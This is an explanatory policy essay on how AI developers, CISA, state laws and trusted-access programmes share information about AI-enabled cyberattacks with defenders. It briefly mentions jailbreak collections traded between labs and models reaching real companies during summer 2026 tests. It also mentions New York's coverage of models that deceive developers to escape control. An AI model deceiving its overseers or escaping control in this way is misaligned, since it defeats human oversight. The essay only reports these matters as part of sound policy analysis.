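The leading Western AI developers share some sensitive information with one another through the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025, its six members at the time (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to do so, according to the Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). The agreement covers information about weaknesses in AI models, threats to those models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, including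 offensive hacking. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents.

Most of this sharing protects AI models rather than ordinary networks. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, which are ways to get around a model's safeguards. A hospital can benefit indirectly, because some attackers lose a tool if OpenAI warns Anthropic about a jailbreak and Anthropic blocks it. But the hospital gets no indicators to search for, because it isn't part of the exchange.

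The Forum plans to admit other AI developers and to explore sharing with governments. It also wants to distribute tools that are too sensitive to publish. It reports that the exchange has led to concrete security improvements, but gives no figures to show how large they were.

### The US playbook and an expiring law

The US government has a channel with wider reach. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* (2025) explains how companies can voluntarily send information to the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with industry. CISA checks the information, removes identifying details, adds context and passes it on under the traffic-light labels. The playbook's checklist includes much of what critics found missing from Anthropic's report on GTG-1002, such as indicators of compromise, techniques from the MITRE framework, and harmful prompts and the model's responses to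 them. The playbook is mainly about attacks on AI systems, but the checklist would also suit attacks that use them.

Companies that share this information rely on a separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. The law protects them from some lawsuits, stops regulators from using the information against them, and exempts the information from public-records requests. But it covers only "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures". A list of malicious internet addresses clearly qualifies, but a general account of how well a model plans attacks may not.

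The law is close to lapsing again. It expired at the end of September 2025, and Congress has since let it lapse and renewed it for short periods. It now runs until 11 December 2026, according to *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* (Starks, 2026). In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to renew it for ten years as part of the annual defence bill. The House version of the bill includes the renewal, but the Senate version doesn't.

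A dispute that has little to do with cyber threats is blocking a long renewal of the cyber information-sharing law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, will accept one only with an amendment to stop the government from pressuring social media companies over speech.

Michael Daniel leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat intelligence. He told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing, though he thinks the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. He also wants Congress to update the law's definitions for AI, for example to cover distillation attacks, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another model on its answers.

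Daniel described two other problems that a renewal wouldn't solve. CISA has been sending fewer alerts, and the standards agency NIST now adds context to only some newly disclosed vulnerabilities. He blames cuts in staff and money. Legal protection makes companies more willing to send information, but a small hospital benefits only if whoever receives that information has time to turn it into advice.

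### Who gets the strongest models

Trusted access means letting only vetted users use a restricted model or a version with fewer safeguards. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that this makes AI companies a new centre of power, because they now help decide which defenders can use the most advanced tools.

| Programme and tier | Who can apply | What it is for |
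|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming flaws |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, for up to 75 users | Authorised break-in tests and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, for up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Much the same work as Defense Access |
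| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced security tests and vulnerability research |

Anthropic and OpenAI treat individuals differently. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), all three of the program's tiers include the Mythos models, so an independent researcher can use them for defensive work. OpenAI keeps its standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, its strongest general model, for Daybreak Blue users, and individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red. An independent researcher therefore gets no more from Astra than any other customer does.

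Vetting takes longer at higher tiers. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has caused delays. It sets no target for Specialized Access, because it reviews each application in depth with the US government. That tier is for teams authorised to test systems such as power grids by attacking them, so operating a grid isn't enough to qualify.

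Some attackers will still gain access. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* acknowledges that vetting won't prevent all misuse. If a programme approved 10,000 users and attackers controlled 0.1% of those accounts, they could use a model with fewer safeguards through ten accounts.

Security requirements for approved users can limit the damage from stolen or misused access. Anthropic requires Defense Access users to replace their API keys at least every seven days. Under that rule, the activist hacker who ran a month-long campaign on stolen keys would have had to keep stealing new ones. From 15 December, Anthropic will stop accepting API keys from Defense Access users. It also normally keeps a record of approved users' activity to look for misuse.

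The same requirements exclude some of the organisations that most need help. A small water company that can't manage two-step logins or frequent key changes won't qualify for even the lowest tier. A testing company less than a year old may struggle to get Red Team Access unless it has other credentials, such as an accreditation or a recent published vulnerability.

Defenders can also benefit from a restricted model without using it directly. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that partners would build the model into their security products. Customers receive alerts or suggested patches but can't ask the model for an exploit. This is probably the most practical route for a hospital with two IT staff, because the supplier does the vetting, setup and checking.

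The output can still be sensitive. An attacker who submitted a copy of someone else's open-source program could receive a list of its flaws, so the provider has to check whose code it is scanning.

### What Glasswing partners may tell others

Defenders with access to a model may not be free to share what it finds. US congressman Josh Gottheimer complained that Anthropic had made Glasswing partners sign a non-disclosure agreement that stopped them from warning others, according to his office's *Gottheimer Praises Anthropic for Taking Action After Addressing His Concerns*. Anthropic replied that there had never been a specific agreement of that kind. Juby Babu reported for Reuters in May 2026 that Anthropic acknowledged having confidentiality rules in its contracts but said the partners had asked for them. Partners were worried about revealing sensitive findings and becoming targets.

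Anthropic relaxed the rules that month. Partners may now share findings, methods, tools and code with other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, government agencies, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public. They must still follow the norms of coordinated disclosure.

The new rules allow partners to share but don't require them to. A bank that develops a good way to search for flaws with Mythos may keep it to itself. The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme* notes that the change lets information from briefings for British banks travel further, but the original 40 to 50 organisations still see the findings first. Mosk's study suggests that partners published far more flaws in their own products after the launch, which is probably the most useful kind of sharing for their customers.

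### Laws that inform agencies

Several governments now require AI developers to report serious incidents. None of the rules below gives a network defender a direct warning.

| Rules | Who receives the report | Deadline | Would an ordinary AI-assisted intrusion count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat | Almost certainly not |
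| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A new office in the state's financial regulator | 72 hours | Almost certainly not |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | Possibly, if it is serious enough |

The American laws set a very high threshold. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* lists the kinds of incident that count in New York, including "the materialization of a catastrophic risk" and a loss of control that causes death or injury. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, New York and California define catastrophic risk in the same way. The definition requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries,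 or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The GTG-1002 campaign would almost certainly not have qualified, even though a state used an AI model against about 30 organisations. The incidents in which models reached real companies during tests in the summer of 2026 probably wouldn't count as a loss of control either, because nobody reported any injuries. New York also covers models that deceive their developers to escape control, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

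Even a qualifying report would contain little that a security team could use. California requires the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the legal database Counsel Stack. New York requires the same four items, and neither list includes indicators of compromise or techniques. California exempts the reports from public-records requests, but officials may share them with the governor, lawmakers, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A federal agency could then warn those at risk, but the state law doesn't require it to.

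Faster reporting makes less difference than the table suggests. New York's deadline is 72 hours and California's is 15 days, a difference that *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls a marked departure. But the attacker at the internet provider reached subscriber records within about seven minutes, so a report under either deadline would have come too late to protect them. A report after three days can still help the next victim if someone passes on the details.

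The EU code comes closest to covering ordinary intrusions, because it has a separate deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. That deadline is counted from when a developer learns that its model was involved, which may never happen. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents whether or not they sign.

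Illinois has taken a different approach in SB 315, which takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster reported in July 2026 that this is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028. An auditor could check whether a company's safeguards match its promises, which outsiders can rarely do, but an annual audit is far too slow to warn anyone about an attack.

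These laws also make some information public, which may help defenders more than the incident reports do. Before releasing a model, a developer covered by California's law must publish a summary of the model's capabilities and the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, according to the think tank Brookings. New York requires the same kind of report, and its new office will also assess developers and publish its own reports every year, according to Government Technology.

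The Frontier Model Forum defends narrow reporting duties, arguing that incident reports exist for oversight, that voluntary sharing is better for early warnings, and that broad duties would give agencies more reports than they could handle. The last argument is weaker for cyber misuse. If Anthropic had reported each of the 832 accounts in its year-long study, an agency would have received about 16 reports a week. The full number of banned accounts was larger, but an agency with enough analysts could probably handle a selection of that size.

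The Forum also warns that companies will share less if joining a voluntary exchange can trigger a legal duty to report. That is a good reason to keep voluntary sharing separate from mandatory reporting, but it doesn't explain why neither channel should pass information to the organisations under attack.

### Large companies, hospitals and other countries

There is a good argument for serving large software makers first. If Microsoft fixes a flaw in Windows, every hospital that installs the update benefits, whereas a hospital that found the same flaw couldn't fix it. The argument doesn't apply to badly configured servers, forgotten accounts and old equipment, which only their owners can fix. Attackers relied heavily on such weaknesses in the autumn of 2026.

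Access has widened since the launch. The June expansion included power, water and healthcare organisations, and NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency reportedly also received access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Anthropic planned to next prioritise more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers. Similar groups can apply to OpenAI for subsidised access, which is not guaranteed, according to its *Apply for Daybreak access credits*.

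Open-source maintainers may need human help more than AI models. In August, Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security, to be paid in Claude credits. Credits can pay for AI-written patches and automated checks, but not for a volunteer's time to review the results. If the fund mostly produces more findings, it could add to the backlog of unfixed flaws. Anthropic is starting with a few large grants to learn what works.

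Organisations outside the United States also risk losing access. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without a licence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains that Anthropic couldn't quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) describes frustration across the security industry.

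For 18 days, defenders who relied on these models had to work without them, while attackers using open-weight models were unaffected. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that other countries should negotiate guaranteed access and keep open-weight models as a backup. Open-weight models are becoming more useful for this purpose. In July, the open-weight model Kimi K3 completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network once in ten attempts, compared with six or seven times for the strongest closed models. Attackers can download it too, so restricting closed models gives defenders only a limited head start.

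The June decision also shows why it matters who controls access. Anthropic can withdraw a user's access at its sole discretion, and the US government can override Anthropic, but a foreign hospital has no say in either decision.

### How many people can keep a secret?

Admitting more defenders increases the chance of a leak. If each of n organisations independently has a chance q of leaking a detail before the fix is ready, the chance of at least one leak is

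1 − (1 − q)^n

Suppose q is 0.5%, which is an invented figure. The chance of a leak is then about 6% with 12 organisations, 22% with 50 and 63% with 200. Those group sizes roughly match the numbers of Glasswing's launch partners, its first participants and its participants after the June expansion.

The 200 organisations don't all need the same details, so the calculation doesn't mean that Glasswing should have stayed small. The maker of a program needs the full description of a flaw, a security firm needs enough to recognise an attack, and a hospital needs only an instruction such as "disconnect this service today". If three organisations know the full details, the chance of a leak at the same q is 1.5%. Sorting recipients this way is slower than sending everyone the same report, and someone has to decide who needs what.

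AI companies now make many of those decisions about their own products. Anthropic itself suggested at Glasswing's launch that an independent body might be ideal for such work in the medium term.

### The August letter and two proposals

The open letter that more than 100 companies signed in August 2026 also called for a joint effort to strengthen cyberdefence, as Crellin (2026), in *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats*, reported. The full text, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, sets out tasks for four groups:

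- Every organisation should treat cyberdefence as urgent and fix its most dangerous weaknesses.
- Security companies should share threat intelligence and tested response plans, and help infrastructure operators install AI-based defences.
- Governments should pay for the defence of essential services and expand trusted access.
- AI companies should provide model access, money, training and practical help.

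The signatories want AI companies to share details selectively, by giving "credible threat assessments" to governments, security partners and open-source maintainers, and by disclosing flaws privately. They also sensibly propose measuring progress by how many organisations are protected, how quickly defenders contain attacks and whether fixes work. But they set no deadlines or sums of money, so nobody can tell from the letter whether a company has done its share. Some signatories also sell the AI tools that they want more organisations to use.

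Hersman proposes a classified AI Threat Fusion Center, where US intelligence agencies and AI companies would exchange information. Companies would contribute suspicious patterns, high-risk prompts and test results, but no identifiable user logs. The government could not use the material to punish the companies. The centre would start with biological and other weapons, partly because cybersecurity already has better channels. Few people would have the necessary clearance, and all of them would be US citizens, so most network defenders would depend on redacted versions.

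Wehner's proposal in *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* would do more for network defenders. Governments would found an Agentic Cybersecurity Exchange, modelled on the Global Signal Exchange, which is a clearing house for signs of online scams. The new exchange would work in the public interest and combine signals about AI agents from model providers, cloud platforms and other companies that agents depend on.

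Combining signals matters because attackers split their work between companies. Suppose an attacker studies a target with one company's model, writes an exploit with another's and rents a server from a third. Each company sees something that 1% of its innocent customers also do. Among 10 million innocent people who use all three companies, each signal alone would flag 100,000. If the signals were independent, about 10 of those people would show all three.

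They wouldn't be fully independent, because a professional security tester might do all three things in an ordinary week. The companies would also have to share enough identifying information to link the accounts, which would raise privacy concerns and make the exchange worth attacking. Companies in the United States would probably want the protection of the 2015 law before taking part.

An exchange would also need rules for who receives its results. Publishing every signal would show attackers which accounts and servers to abandon. But if only the companies that supplied the signals received the results, hospitals would be no better informed than they are now. Security products could load the indicators automatically, so that small organisations benefit without handling the underlying data. Attackers who run open-weight models on their own machines would appear in the exchange only if they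 left traces elsewhere, such as on a rented server or a victim's network.
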